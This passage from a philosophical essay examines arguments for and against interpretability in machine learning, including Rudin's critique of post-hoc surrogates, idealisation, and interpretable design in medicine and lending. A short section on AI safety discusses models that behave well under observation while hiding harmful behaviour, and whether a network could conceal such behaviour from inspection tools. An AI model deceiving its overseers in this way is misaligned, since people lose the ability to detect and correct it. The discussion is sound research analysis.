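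These results count against choosing a system by its accuracy alone. They do not show that explanations would fix the problem, and in most of the experiments Buijsman cites, common explanation methods did little to help. A reliabilist can also simply test the doctor and the system together and treat the pair as the process whose reliability matters. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produces better final results than the alternatives, his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

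Buijsman also argues that knowing the reasons behind decisions helps improve them over time. A person who thinks a decision rested on bad reasoning can't argue against that reasoning without knowing what it was, and developers who know why a model went wrong may be able to repair it more precisely. Sometimes the pattern of errors is enough to suggest the cause. When Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an orange traffic light, the likely cause was obvious from the moon's shape and colour. Many errors are subtler. But Buijsman admits that his hope for precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to change a network other than training it again.

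### Robbins's catch-22

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Scott Robbins argues that the requirement for explanations should apply to decisions rather than to whoever or whatever makes them. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but he doesn't mind if she has no idea why she suddenly started to dance. He thinks it is as odd to demand that AI in general be explicable as it would be to demand this of children.

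Many uses of AI are harmless enough that nobody needs an explanation. Robbins's examples include the Go-playing program AlphaGo, software that flags credit card transactions as possible fraud, and a system that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The emergency call system was 93 per cent accurate, against 73 per cent for human operators, and detected the arrest 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins argues that it can't cause harm, since the worst it can do is miss a case that the operator might have missed anyway. His argument assumes that operators stay as alert as before. Dell'Acqua's recruiters became less alert, and an operator who had learned to rely on the system might miss an arrest that she would once have recognised.

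For decisions that do require an explanation, Robbins sees a catch-22. An explanation lets a person accept or overrule an output only if that person knows which considerations are acceptable. But someone who knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program, whose rules anyone can read, and would not need machine learning. He concludes that people should not use machine learning for these decisions.

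Buijsman answers that people can often judge reasons they can't turn into rules. Nearly everyone can recognise a cat and can tell whether someone else has identified one on the right basis, but nobody has written down exact rules for what counts as a cat. Passengers can tell good driving from bad without being able to specify how to drive. Developers turned to machine learning because rules for such abilities are hard to write.

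Buijsman's reply is convincing, but a simpler objection to Robbins is that rejecting a bad reason takes less knowledge than listing all the good ones. A judge may be certain that skin colour should not affect a prisoner's risk score without knowing how to combine age, past offences and employment into a formula. Robbins himself gives the example of a judge who rejects a "high-risk" label because it rests on race. An explanation could help that judge even though she could not have written the program.

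Robbins's argument does hold where people can't judge the reasons at all. If a model predicts a disease from a pattern that no doctor recognises, a description of the pattern won't help a doctor decide whether to accept the prediction, though it might interest a researcher. Robbins opposes only the moral requirement for explanations, and accepts this kind of use. His example is an accurate weather model whose explanations could teach people about the weather.

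### The comparison with human judgement

People trust human experts whose minds they can't inspect, so it may seem unfair to expect more of a model. Peters (2024) makes this argument about science in *Living with Uncertainty*, replying to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen. Koskinen thinks scientists can make public everything that others need to evaluate a conclusion, whereas nobody can guarantee that an opaque model used all the relevant features of its data and no others. Peters points out that nobody can guarantee this for a human classifier either, because irrelevant features can influence people unconsciously. Scientists can't give an accurate account of the mental processes behind a classification, so either they can't make public everything others need, or others don't need that account and it is unclear why they would need one from a model.

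London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and underestimate statistical methods. A model is also easier to test than a doctor. An engineer can run a thousand cases through a model, change one entry in each, and run them again, but a doctor would get tired and remember the cases.

The comparison is a good argument against demanding a complete account of a model's inner workings. It is weaker against the demand for reasons, because people do give each other reasons. Buijsman grants that these explanations are imperfect, but other people can still use them to decide whether to agree. He suspects that people would have stopped putting so much effort into giving and assessing reasons if it did not improve their decisions, which is a plausible guess but not evidence.

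Whether a stated reason is useful depends on what someone wants it for. If a radiologist says she diagnosed cancer because of a shadow in the left lung, a colleague can look at the shadow and judge whether it supports the diagnosis, even if something else prompted her conclusion. A model could offer the same benefit by pointing to evidence that people can check, whether or not it used that evidence to produce its output. But an employer who rejects candidates because of their race can also cite reasons that sound respectable. To expose him, someone has to find out what influenced his decisions, and the reasons he gives won't help much with that. Investigators would compare how he treated similar candidates, which is the kind of outcome test that Krishnan recommends for models.

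People also have a lifetime's experience of other people's mistakes. Passengers know roughly what a tired or distracted driver might do wrong, but few would have expected a car to slow down on a motorway because of the moon. A model with the same error rate as a person could be harder to supervise because its errors are harder to anticipate.

### Goals that nobody can fully specify

The substitutes for interpretability that critics favour all require someone to decide what to test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) bases its case for interpretability on situations where nobody can list everything that should be tested.

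They agree that many systems need no explanation, either because a bad result has no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include sorting letters by postal code and avoiding collisions between aircraft. The aircraft example shows how their view differs from Robbins's, since they see no need for an explanation even though the possible harm is enormous.

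They argue that the need for interpretability comes from an incomplete formulation of the problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be. When the formulation leaves out part of the goal, nobody can calculate the size of the error, because nothing in the formulation measures it. For example, a clinical system might score perfectly on its own measure by choosing the treatments that best control cholesterol, but still give poor advice because it ignores whether patients will keep taking them.

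Specifications of safety and fairness are often incomplete in this way. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A lender can forbid discrimination against certain groups and still overlook another bias. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and were later found to reflect gender stereotypes that their developers had not intended. An explanation may help someone notice such a gap by showing her something she would object to but had not thought to test for.

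This is the best general answer to Krishnan. If auditors know which groups to compare, they can compare outcomes and may learn little more from an explanation. Otherwise, they need some way to find out what to look for. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves call explanations only one of the ways to make gaps visible. Auditors can also read through the training data, look for clusters of errors or interview people whom the model has refused. An explanation can also leave out the fact that would have alerted someone, as when a list of the five most important inputs does not reveal a serious problem with the sixth.

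### The same dispute in AI safety

*EIS II* turns Krishnan's argument into a parable for AI safety researchers, based on a real case in which an image classifier labelled black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice identifies neurons and weights in a network that seem to detect human and gorilla faces. She writes a paper with five kinds of evidence for her account of how they work. Another researcher edits the network as her account suggests, and it starts to label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices how few black people the training data contains and suggests adding more. Retraining mostly fixes the problem.

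Bob wins because the author wrote the story that way. The shortage of black people in the training data was real, but nobody tested the two methods against each other. The parable shows that a detailed study of a network can be the wrong tool for a particular job. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether Bob would have done as well if the cause of the fault had not been visible in the data.

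In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a long criticism of interpretability's "theories of impact", accounts of how the research would make AI safer. Like Krishnan, he judged the research by its purpose. A particularly important purpose was detecting deception, where a model behaves well under observation while hiding harmful behaviour. A forum reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, condenses his case into three general objections and answers each. Unlike Krishnan's argument, these objections concern whether interpretability can serve its purpose at all, more than whether something else could serve it instead.

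One objection, from cryptography, is that a large network has enough capacity to hide its behaviour from any inspection tool. The reply is that this is possible in principle, but we can infer little from it about the networks that training actually produces. Similarly, no method can prove whether every possible computer program is correct, yet engineers do prove that some useful programs are.

Another objection is that a complete account of a network, neuron by neuron, would be prohibitively difficult and expensive. Some defenders of interpretability agree, but deny that safety requires one. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel, because small-scale details affect the structure only through a few measurable properties. If networks separate into levels in a similar way, researchers might detect deception at a high level and ignore most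 of what happens below it. Nobody has shown that networks separate this way, and these defenders admit that it may be hard to prove.

The objection the author takes most seriously is that very capable AI may arrive before interpretability can track complicated behaviour. The reply compares the field to early twentieth-century physics, when researchers had many new ways to study atoms but did not know which of their findings were fundamental. Its author thinks modest extensions of existing techniques might be enough for safety, but also that the whole approach might be on the wrong track.

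The reply is deliberately limited to refuting a blanket objection, which requires only one plausible future in which the objection fails. Its author does not consider any of the futures described to be certain, or even more likely than not. This is enough to justify doing some interpretability research, but not releasing a model because an interpretability tool found no deception in it. The author also does not claim that the research matters more than testing models from the outside.

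### What "one useful tool" still has to show

A defender of interpretability could drop the claim that anyone needs it and say only that a certain kind of explanation is one useful tool for a certain purpose. None of the four arguments refutes this weaker claim. Krishnan says nearly the same about discrimination, and Robbins says outright that explanations can be useful. A reliable process may justify a doctor's belief, but more information could still be useful to her.

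The smaller claim, that interpretability is useful, also supports less. A regulator who wants to ban opaque models from some decision has to show that nothing else would protect people adequately, and showing that interpretability is useful does not establish this. A company that accepts a less accurate model because it is interpretable has to show that the benefit outweighs the extra errors, as London argues about patients. Even a company that gives up no accuracy has to spend money on explanations that it could have spent on better tests.

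A defender of interpretability should therefore compare it with other tools for the same purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend testing explanations on the real task, such as whether they help people identify errors or reduce discrimination, with explanations written by people as a baseline. That baseline shows whether a method explains well, but answering Krishnan also requires a group that gets no explanations and spends its time on another approach to the task.

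The test could be run on discrimination in lending. Engineers build 20 loan models and plant a fault in half of them. Some faults raise the refusal rate for a group that auditors already monitor. Others penalise people who recently changed their surname, which would mostly affect women and which nobody has asked the auditors to check. One team of auditors gets outcome data and the training data, a second gets explanations, and a third gets everything. All three have the same number of hours. If the third team finds no more faults than the first, the explanations added nothing. If it finds the surname fault and the first team misses it, the explanations added something that matters. False alarms would count against each team, and the first team should be free to use software that searches for badly treated groups, since a real auditor could.

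Which methods compete with interpretability depends on the purpose. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: making sure that models work beyond their training data, and helping clinicians and machines decide well together. Grote considers explanation methods alongside reliabilism and models that are interpretable by design. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and can help clinicians justify their decisions. An experiment could test the claim about accuracy by comparing explanations with better training for clinicians, or with warnings when a case is unusual.

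Sometimes the best alternative to interpreting a model is to change its role. Buijsman recommends keeping an opaque system's output out of the final decision. He describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctor then decides from the results. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read the images independently, instead of the usual two radiologists, and a flag from either led to further examination. This took less work and detected more cancers. After reviewing the medical debate, Blackman concludes that the arguments against autonomous black boxes are compelling but do not rule out every medical AI system that lacks explainability.

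Buijsman's third example is a health insurer that uses a model to screen claims. The insurer pays the claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without using the model. A person whose claim is rejected can ask the employee for reasons. Those reasons do not involve the score, so an explanation of the score would do little for her. It could matter a great deal if the model rejected claims by itself.

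## The argument that simplified explanations misdescribe the model

If the insurer's model did reject claims by itself, a claimant who asked why would probably get the output of a method such as LIME, because nobody could follow the model's own calculations. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds interpretable models, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such explanations "must be wrong". She agrees that people need to understand the models behind high-stakes decisions, but she objects to building a second model to explain the first.

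### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate that reproduces most of what the black box does. If a lender's surrogate gave the same output as its black box for every possible applicant, the lender could make its decisions with the surrogate, which people can understand, and would no longer need the black box. If the outputs differ for some applicants, the surrogate explains decisions that the black box did not make. So as long as the lender still needs its black box, any surrogate will give the wrong output for at least one possible applicant.

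Rudin's example is a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time and is therefore wrong 10 per cent of the time. The lender might fit a small decision tree to its neural network, find that the two agree on 90 of 100 past applicants, and give the tree to its branch managers to explain refusals. For each new applicant the tree gives a definite answer, such as "refuse, because income is below £25,000 and debts are above £5,000". Its answers are just as definite when it disagrees with the network, so a manager who looks only at the tree can't tell which cases those are. The 90 per cent figure doesn't help her, since it is an average over the sample.

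A manager who can run the network could compare its outputs with the tree's to find the ten cases where they disagree, but she would have no explanation for the network's decisions in those cases. The disagreements might also be mostly in one group. If 20 of the 100 applicants are self-employed and all ten disagreements are among them, the tree is wrong about half of the self-employed applicants and none of the others.

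Rudin infers that if people can't trust the explanations, they can't trust the black box either. I think this goes too far, because a network can be accurate even if the tree describes it badly. The lender would need other grounds for trusting it, such as tests on new cases.

The first half of the dilemma is also limited, because it applies only to a surrogate from which people could work out the output for every applicant. A narrower explanation can be exact about what it covers without making the black box unnecessary. The anchor "a FICO score of 649 or less gives 'bad loan'" could hold for everyone with such a score, but the lender would still need its model for everyone else. A claim like "higher debts never improve an applicant's chances" could be true of all applicants without determining the decision for any one of them.

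A surrogate that made the black box unnecessary would be welcome. Grote describes how Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean transferred what a group of deep networks had learned into one simpler network. Rudin herself accepts that black boxes can help people explore their data, as long as they are not usually the end product.

### Right outputs, wrong reasons

Rudin thinks it matters more that a surrogate can match nearly all of a model's outputs while using different inputs. Most models that predict reoffending take age and criminal history as inputs but not race. In all of Rudin's datasets, however, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race alone. A defendant might then hear that the model predicted his arrest because he is black, even though race was not one of its inputs.

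Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and part of a non-linear effect of age may have appeared in the linear model as an effect of race. Because the owner of COMPAS keeps the formula secret, Rudin says only that it may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history.

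The difference affects what people should do next. If a model uses race, its developers can remove that input. If it instead uses criminal history, and criminal history reflects unequal policing, there is no race input to remove, and a court has to decide whether a model should use criminal history at all.

In the lender's case, then, at least ten explanations are wrong. There could be more among the 90 applicants on whom the tree and the network agree, because the tree might refuse some of them for their income and the network for their debts. Comparing the decisions would not reveal this.

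Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. "The model gives higher scores to black defendants" could be a true and important summary. Her objection does not apply to this qualified claim, but the claim no longer explains why a particular defendant got his score.

An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky. The map for the label "husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both may correctly mark the part of the picture that the network used, but they don't show why it chose "husky" over "transverse flute".

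### Checking the explanation method

Durán and Jongsma, who defend reliabilism about medical AI, have a different reason to doubt explanation methods. Suppose a doctor uses a tool, P, to produce heatmaps of what a black box, A, relied on. The heatmaps give her a belief about how A works, but P might have ignored variables that matter, so she needs a reason to think the belief is true. Durán and Jongsma conclude that P must be transparent before she can be justified in believing that it has made A transparent. If she needs another tool to make P transparent, that tool must be transparent too, and so on without end.

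Buijsman replies that this conflates two worries. One is that P might itself be a black box, which is rarely true because most explanation methods do not involve machine learning. The other is that people might know exactly how P works and still not know whether it describes A correctly. Buijsman concedes that this is a real question for linear approximations and decision trees. But it leads to a regress only if every check on P requires another tool that also needs checking.

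An engineer can often check an explanation without having to explain how a program found it. If the program proposes that an income of £45,000 would have reversed a loan refusal, she can enter that figure and see whether the model approves the loan. She can check a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the model's on new cases.

It is easy to confirm that £45,000 reverses the decision but harder to confirm that no smaller change would. Sullivan (2024) notes in *SIDEs* that some search methods can reach different answers to that question. Buijsman is also rather generous to heatmaps when he says their fidelity is not directly in question. Grote cites experiments by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in which the maps often stayed the same when the researchers replaced a trained network with an untrained one. Such maps can't describe what the network learned, because they don't depend on it. Still,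 Adebayo's team found this fault through a simple comparison and didn't need a further tool to explain the maps, which supports Buijsman's main point.

The regress is also an odd argument for reliabilists to make. If engineers have thoroughly tested an explanation method on models like the doctor's, by reliabilist standards she is justified in believing its output, even if the method is opaque. Durán and Jongsma could say that she might as well rely on tests of the diagnostic model itself, but those tests would show how often the model is right, while the explanation is about what the model relied on in this case.

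### Explaining with models that are false

Rudin treats any mismatch between an explanation and a model as a defect. Scientists, though, often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that the particles of a gas do not interact, although they do. Philosophers call a deliberate distortion like this an idealisation, and Fleisher (2023) argues that explanation methods produce idealised models of black boxes.

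Sullivan summarises Fleisher's 2022 argument that methods such as LIME simplify, pick out the factors that made a difference to a decision, and concentrate on one causal pattern among many. For example, when LIME leaves an applicant's postcode off its list of factors, it treats the postcode as having no effect. That may be false, but the falsehood is useful if the effect was too small to change the decision.

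Physicists have good reason to accept the ideal gas law because they can add terms for the interactions between particles and show that, at low pressure and high temperature, these terms make almost no difference. They also know that the law fails at high pressure, where they use other equations. Sullivan contrasts this with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM used for nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later removed this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. Both models contained falsehoods, but those in the Dutch model distorted the answer to the question it was being used to settle.

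Some idealisations do distort factors that matter. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduction is asexual. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, and these differences affect how traits spread, but ignoring them makes it easier to see how returning favours benefits a bat over time. This works because the biologists want to understand one general pattern. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her wants the factors that decided her own case, so an explanation that set one of them aside for clarity would not answer her question.

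Sullivan points out that idealisations in science usually sacrifice local detail to capture something general, whereas LIME distorts the model as a whole to describe one decision. She suggests that this may be a new kind of idealisation, which would need its own justification. The analogy with physics therefore shows that an explanation can be false in some respects and still be good, but it doesn't show that any particular output of LIME is a good explanation.

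### Explanations above the level of computation

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends simplified explanations by comparing them with the reasons people give each other. If a council bans tall buildings, residents who want to judge the ban would learn more from a sentence or two about what the councillors believed and wanted than from scans of every councillor's brain in the weeks before the vote. The councillors might have believed, for example, that the ban was necessary to protect local parks.

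Zerilli borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do: from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it is a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone playing chess against a computer does best to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, and to expect one of the three or four strongest moves. Tracing the electrons would be more accurate but take far too long. Zerilli thinks the description in terms of beliefs and goals is worth using if it makes the machine's behaviour easier to predict, though he doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs.

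He argues that people can often judge whether a decision was justified using an explanation that is short enough to understand and lets them predict, much better than chance, what the system will do with other inputs. Suppose a parole model is explained by the rule that an offender is high-risk if the offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the offender is over 21. Anyone can predict from this rule that an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 will be classed as low-risk. They can also argue about whether the rule is good, even if the network computes something much more complicated.

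Zerilli applies this standard to Rudin's example. He accepts that an explanation based on race would be somewhat misleading if the model used only age and criminal history. But he would still consider the explanation valuable if it accurately predicted the model's scores, because it would reflect a real correlation.

I think this sets too weak a standard for prediction. As long as race and criminal history are correlated, both explanations will predict the scores about equally well. To find out which is right, we have to look at cases that break the correlation, such as a black defendant with no record and a white defendant of the same age with a long one. The first should get the higher score if race determines the score, and the second should if criminal history does. Zerilli's standard doesn't require such a test, only that explanations of machines be as accurate as the ones people give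 for their own decisions. He admits that it may be impossible to measure how accurate those are.

Brevity and accuracy can also conflict. Zerilli notes that when many inputs contribute about equally to a decision, a short list of them may predict badly and a full list may be too long to understand. A lender in that position has to sacrifice either brevity or accuracy, which is close to Rudin's dilemma. Zerilli also says that people need a deeper explanation when a system malfunctions, and that even a detailed one may not be enough when a system relies on a correlation nobody can make sense of.

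In *Position: In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) similarly defends post-hoc methods in science. Human experts can perform reliably and then explain their performance in terms that do not match how they did it. Oh treats this gap as a basic feature of expertise and asks why people who accept it in experts are so suspicious of it in explanations of models. Oh argues that scientists can gain knowledge from post-hoc explanations if they keep their interpretations within limits set by empirical tests.

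That is a sensible policy for a biologist whose model appears to link a protein to a disease. She can test the link in the laboratory, and if it holds up, it hardly matters whether the explanation described her model correctly. But a defendant who asks whether his age counted against him in the model is asking about the model itself, and no experiment on the causes of crime would answer that.

### The limits an idealisation has to state

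Sullivan proposes a framework for telling successful idealisations from deceptive ones. Developers should say what an explanation is for, what kind of idealisation it uses and why that kind suits the purpose. They should also set a standard for success and a test of whether the explanation meets it, then check that the people who receive it understand its limits. Physicists can often skip the last step because they know where the ideal gas law is inaccurate, but a loan applicant has no way of knowing where a list of weighted features misdescribes the model.

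Her example of a standard comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She offers three ways to turn this standard into a test. In the formulas, b is the black box and e is the explanation model.

| Test | Formula | What it requires for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Map | b(x) = e(x) for every input x | The tree and the network agree on every applicant |
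| Elimination | b(X − Y) = b(X) for any set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant | The applicant's refusal stands when engineers remove the features that her explanation leaves out |
| Prob | P(rule holds for x) > t | One of the other tests holds with a probability above a chosen threshold t |

The map test leads to Rudin's dilemma because a surrogate that passed it could replace the model. The elimination test avoids the dilemma because an explanation can pass it for one applicant and fail it for the next. It also reveals the error about race. An explanation that mentions only race implies that age and criminal history are irrelevant. Removing those two inputs would change the model's predictions, so the explanation fails the test even if it matched nearly every output.

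Elimination is hard to carry out because a network that expects a figure for income can't run without one. Engineers have to fill the gap with an average or a range of plausible values, and the result may depend on their choice. Sullivan knew of no experimental test that captured elimination, but I think the test for anchors comes close because it varies the features that a rule leaves out. With its 95 per cent threshold, the test is roughly elimination combined with prob.

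She concludes that LIME and SHAP risk failing as idealisations of this kind, partly because surrogates don't match the original model often enough. A probabilistic standard might be enough for an engineer looking for faults, but an applicant who has been refused usually wants the actual reason, not just the most probable one.

Counterfactual explanations show why the purpose matters. The person who writes one has to choose which change to mention, even if, as supporters say, the explanation can't be false because it comes from the black box itself. Sullivan observes that the best choice depends on whether the applicant wants to understand the decision or to reverse it. If her age did most to lower her score, it can't be part of advice on reversing the decision, because she can't change it. The statement about £45,000 would be exact but could still leave out the main reason for the refusal.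 It might also be poor advice, because if she changed jobs to earn more, she would lose her long record with one employer, and the model might lower her score for that.

Sullivan also considers using several explanation methods together, much as chemists use two models of molecular bonds with incompatible assumptions because each captures something the other misses. Fleisher makes a related proposal, applying idealisation to the problem that explanation methods often disagree. This approach is plausible when the methods answer different questions, as SHAP and a counterfactual do. It is less plausible when two runs of LIME give different main reasons for the same refusal, because both answer the same question and at least one is wrong. Sullivan adds that nobody has a good rule for combining conflicting explanations, and that several explanations could confuse people who are not engineers.

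### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin's solution is to avoid the second model. A model that people can understand directly serves as its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe it. Developers can build such a model by restricting its form, for example by limiting the number of inputs or requiring that the predicted risk never fall as a particular input rises.

Her main example is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on reoffending. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She adds that if clerks made mistakes in 1 per cent of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys would contain at least one. (With 130 independent entries, the figure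 would be about 73 per cent.)

Anyone can see from these rules that a 19-year-old man with no record is classed as a future offender. Many people would find that unfair, and they could say so in court without hiring an expert. The rules' unfairness is much easier to find and dispute than that of COMPAS, though legibility alone doesn't make them fairer. A judge could also see that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

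Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more from understanding its results, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Rudin wrote that she had not yet met a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box. Her testimony is useful because she has worked on many such problems, but most of her examples involve tables of meaningful features, and she agrees that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

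Grote conditionally defends interpretable design for medical imaging, which makes up much of medical AI. He distinguishes a strong version, which uses simple models such as decision trees, from a moderate version, which builds interpretable parts into a deep network. He doubts that the strong version can work for tasks like reading scans, because the studies in which models matched medical experts at diagnosing from images all used deep learning. He is more hopeful about the moderate version.

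His case study is a system by Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues that estimates whether a lesion on a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images. The network learned typical examples of these edges, and the training penalised it for using irrelevant parts of an image. For a new patient, the system highlights the region it used and compares that region with examples from earlier cases. This is closer to how radiologists reason than an ordinary saliency map is.

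The radiologists scored 0.91 on AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy, and the system scored about 0.07 lower. Grote describes this as coming close. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so the radiologists ranked about 9 pairs in 100 wrongly and the system about 16. That seems a large difference when the result helps to decide who has a biopsy. Grote adds that nobody yet knows how the system compares with an unrestricted network, or whether it helps doctors make fewer mistakes.

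Grote would accept some loss of accuracy for a model whose behaviour is stable across hospitals. The most accurate models on a benchmark may outperform others partly because they rely on quirks in its data. For example, Alex DeGrave and colleagues found that many models for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays had relied on text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote acknowledges that his argument is empirical, so better networks could overturn it. It is also weaker for diseases that doctors understand poorly, because developers have less medical knowledge to build into the model.

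The moderate version doesn't fully escape Rudin's dilemma either. Grote asks whether it matters if developers build an attention map into a network's last layers or add it afterwards. In the mammogram system, the comparison with earlier cases is a real step in the calculation, so the explanation is faithful to that step. But a deep network still computes the similarity, and a doctor can't see how. She might assume that two lesions match because of their ragged edges when the network matched them on brightness.

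### Approximately right, within stated bounds

Someone who claims that an explanation is approximately right, within stated bounds, accepts the second half of Rudin's dilemma, that the explanation is wrong somewhere. This answers the charge of misdescription if the bounds are correct and apply to what the person claims to explain. A lender's statement that "the tree agrees with our network on about 90 per cent of applicants" can be true of the outputs, but the lender can't use it to support a claim about the reasons for them.

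Whether such a claim is useful depends on who receives it. An auditor who wants a rough picture of the lender's policy can use a tree that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases. A refused applicant can't rely on it unless she knows whether her case is one of the exceptions. The lender could help by finding out where the tree fails. If the errors fall among the self-employed, it could restrict the claim to salaried applicants. It should test the restricted claim on new cases, because it chose the restriction after seeing the old ones. Suppose it draws 300 new salaried applicants at random and finds no disagreement. If the true error rate were 1 in 100, the chance of this result would be only about 5 per cent, so the rate is probably lower. A salaried applicant would then have good reason to think the tree matches the model in her case.

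To learn whether the tree also gives the right reason, she would need something like the elimination test on her own file. If the tree rejects her application because of her income and debts, the lender could hold those two figures fixed, vary everything else and see whether the network still rejects it. That would be a claim about one person, checked on the model that made the decision, and Rudin's dilemma doesn't apply to it. Rudin could still ask why the lender didn't use a simpler model in the first place, and if one were equally accurate, the lender would have no good answer. The self-employed applicants would still have no explanation. The lender would need either an interpretable model for them or an employee who could decide their cases without the network and give reasons.

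## A philosophical definition of local, partial and approximate interpretation

The claim that a tree matches the lender's network for salaried applicants is weaker than the claim that people can understand the network, and a claim based on a test of one applicant's file is weaker still. Erasmus and colleagues offer an exact account of how these weaker claims relate to a full explanation of a model. They assume that anyone who has a network's weights can already explain its outputs. In their view, people can't understand this explanation, and interpretation means turning it into one they can.

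Erasmus and his co-authors were responding to a puzzle about medical AI. Many writers assume that networks become less explainable as they become more accurate, because solving hard problems accurately requires complexity. Many also assume that nobody can judge whether a system is trustworthy without explanations of its outputs. Together, these assumptions imply that a more accurate system is harder to trust, even though accuracy should be a reason to trust it. Erasmus and his co-authors reject the first assumption.

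### Why added complexity leaves an explanation standing

Their test case is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to judge the density of breast tissue from mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. The 18-layer network sorts mammograms into four classes, from fatty to dense. It agreed with expert radiologists on 77 per cent of test images, and on 90 per cent when a hospital tried it in the clinic. Grote's case study concerned a different network, which judged lesions.

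Erasmus and colleagues apply four well-known theories of scientific explanation to this network. In each theory, some process, such as a deduction, connects the explanans to the explanandum.

| Theory | What an explanation must contain | Everyday example | The mammogram network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A valid deduction from true premises, including at least one law | Magnets attract ferrous metals, and someone brought a magnet near, so the steel bearing moved | The weights, the numbers in the image and the rule that the most probable class wins together entail "dense" |
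| Inductive-statistical | A statistical law that makes the event probable | A patient has breast cancer because she has a mutated BRCA1 gene, which makes it more likely | Facts about the training procedure and data make it probable that the outputs are accurate |
| Causal-mechanical | Causal processes and the points where they interact | Two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, meet and cancel out | Signals pass through the layers and combine at the nodes |
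| New mechanist | Entities and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon | Ribosomes and RNA molecules assemble a protein | Nodes and layers process an image until the last layer gives a class |

A deductive explanation of a single classification would list every weight in all 18 layers. It would be too long for any radiologist to follow, but still valid. Suppose a law L and some facts E entail an outcome x. If we replace L with a hundred more detailed laws that jointly entail it, those laws and E still entail x. Similarly, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. The paper's indefeasibility thesis is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable.

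The thesis is weakest for statistical explanations. Adding a relevant fact to such an explanation can lower the probability of the outcome, perhaps from 90 per cent to 20. Erasmus and his co-authors would still count it as an explanation, but a less successful one. Carl Hempel, who devised this theory of statistical explanation, would not, because he required the premises to make the event highly probable.

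The thesis also counts very bad explanations as explanations. If someone explains why salt dissolved and adds that a witch had hexed it, the authors would say the explanation is much worse but still an explanation. They accept this consequence because they want to separate being an explanation from being a good one.

Understanding is different because it depends partly on the person. Several philosophers hold that understanding something requires both having an explanation of it and grasping that explanation, so people can explain things they don't understand. In Henk de Regt's version, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its typical consequences without calculating them exactly. An engineer might be able to do this with a description that a radiologist can't follow, but if the description becomes complex enough, the engineer won't be able to follow it either.

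### From one explanation to another

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as a process that starts with an explanation someone finds hard to understand (the interpretandum) and ends with a second one that should be easier (the interpretans). The process includes showing how the two are related. They define interpretability as the ability to provide such an interpretation, and they classify interpretations in three ways.

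An interpretation is partial if it keeps the same explanandum and changes only the explanans or the process that connects them. For example, mathematicians have a computer-checked proof that four colours are enough for any map. A two-page proof of the same theorem from the same premises would be a partial interpretation of that proof. In a total interpretation, all three parts change. If an explanation of the mammogram network mentions an unexplained variable v throughout, someone who discovers that v stands for tissue that looks white on the image can rewrite every part in those terms.

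"Partial" therefore does not mean "incomplete" here. A study that explains one neuron and ignores the rest of the network has partial coverage, but that doesn't make it a partial interpretation. The paper has no separate term for partial coverage, although it is one of the most common ways to limit a claim.

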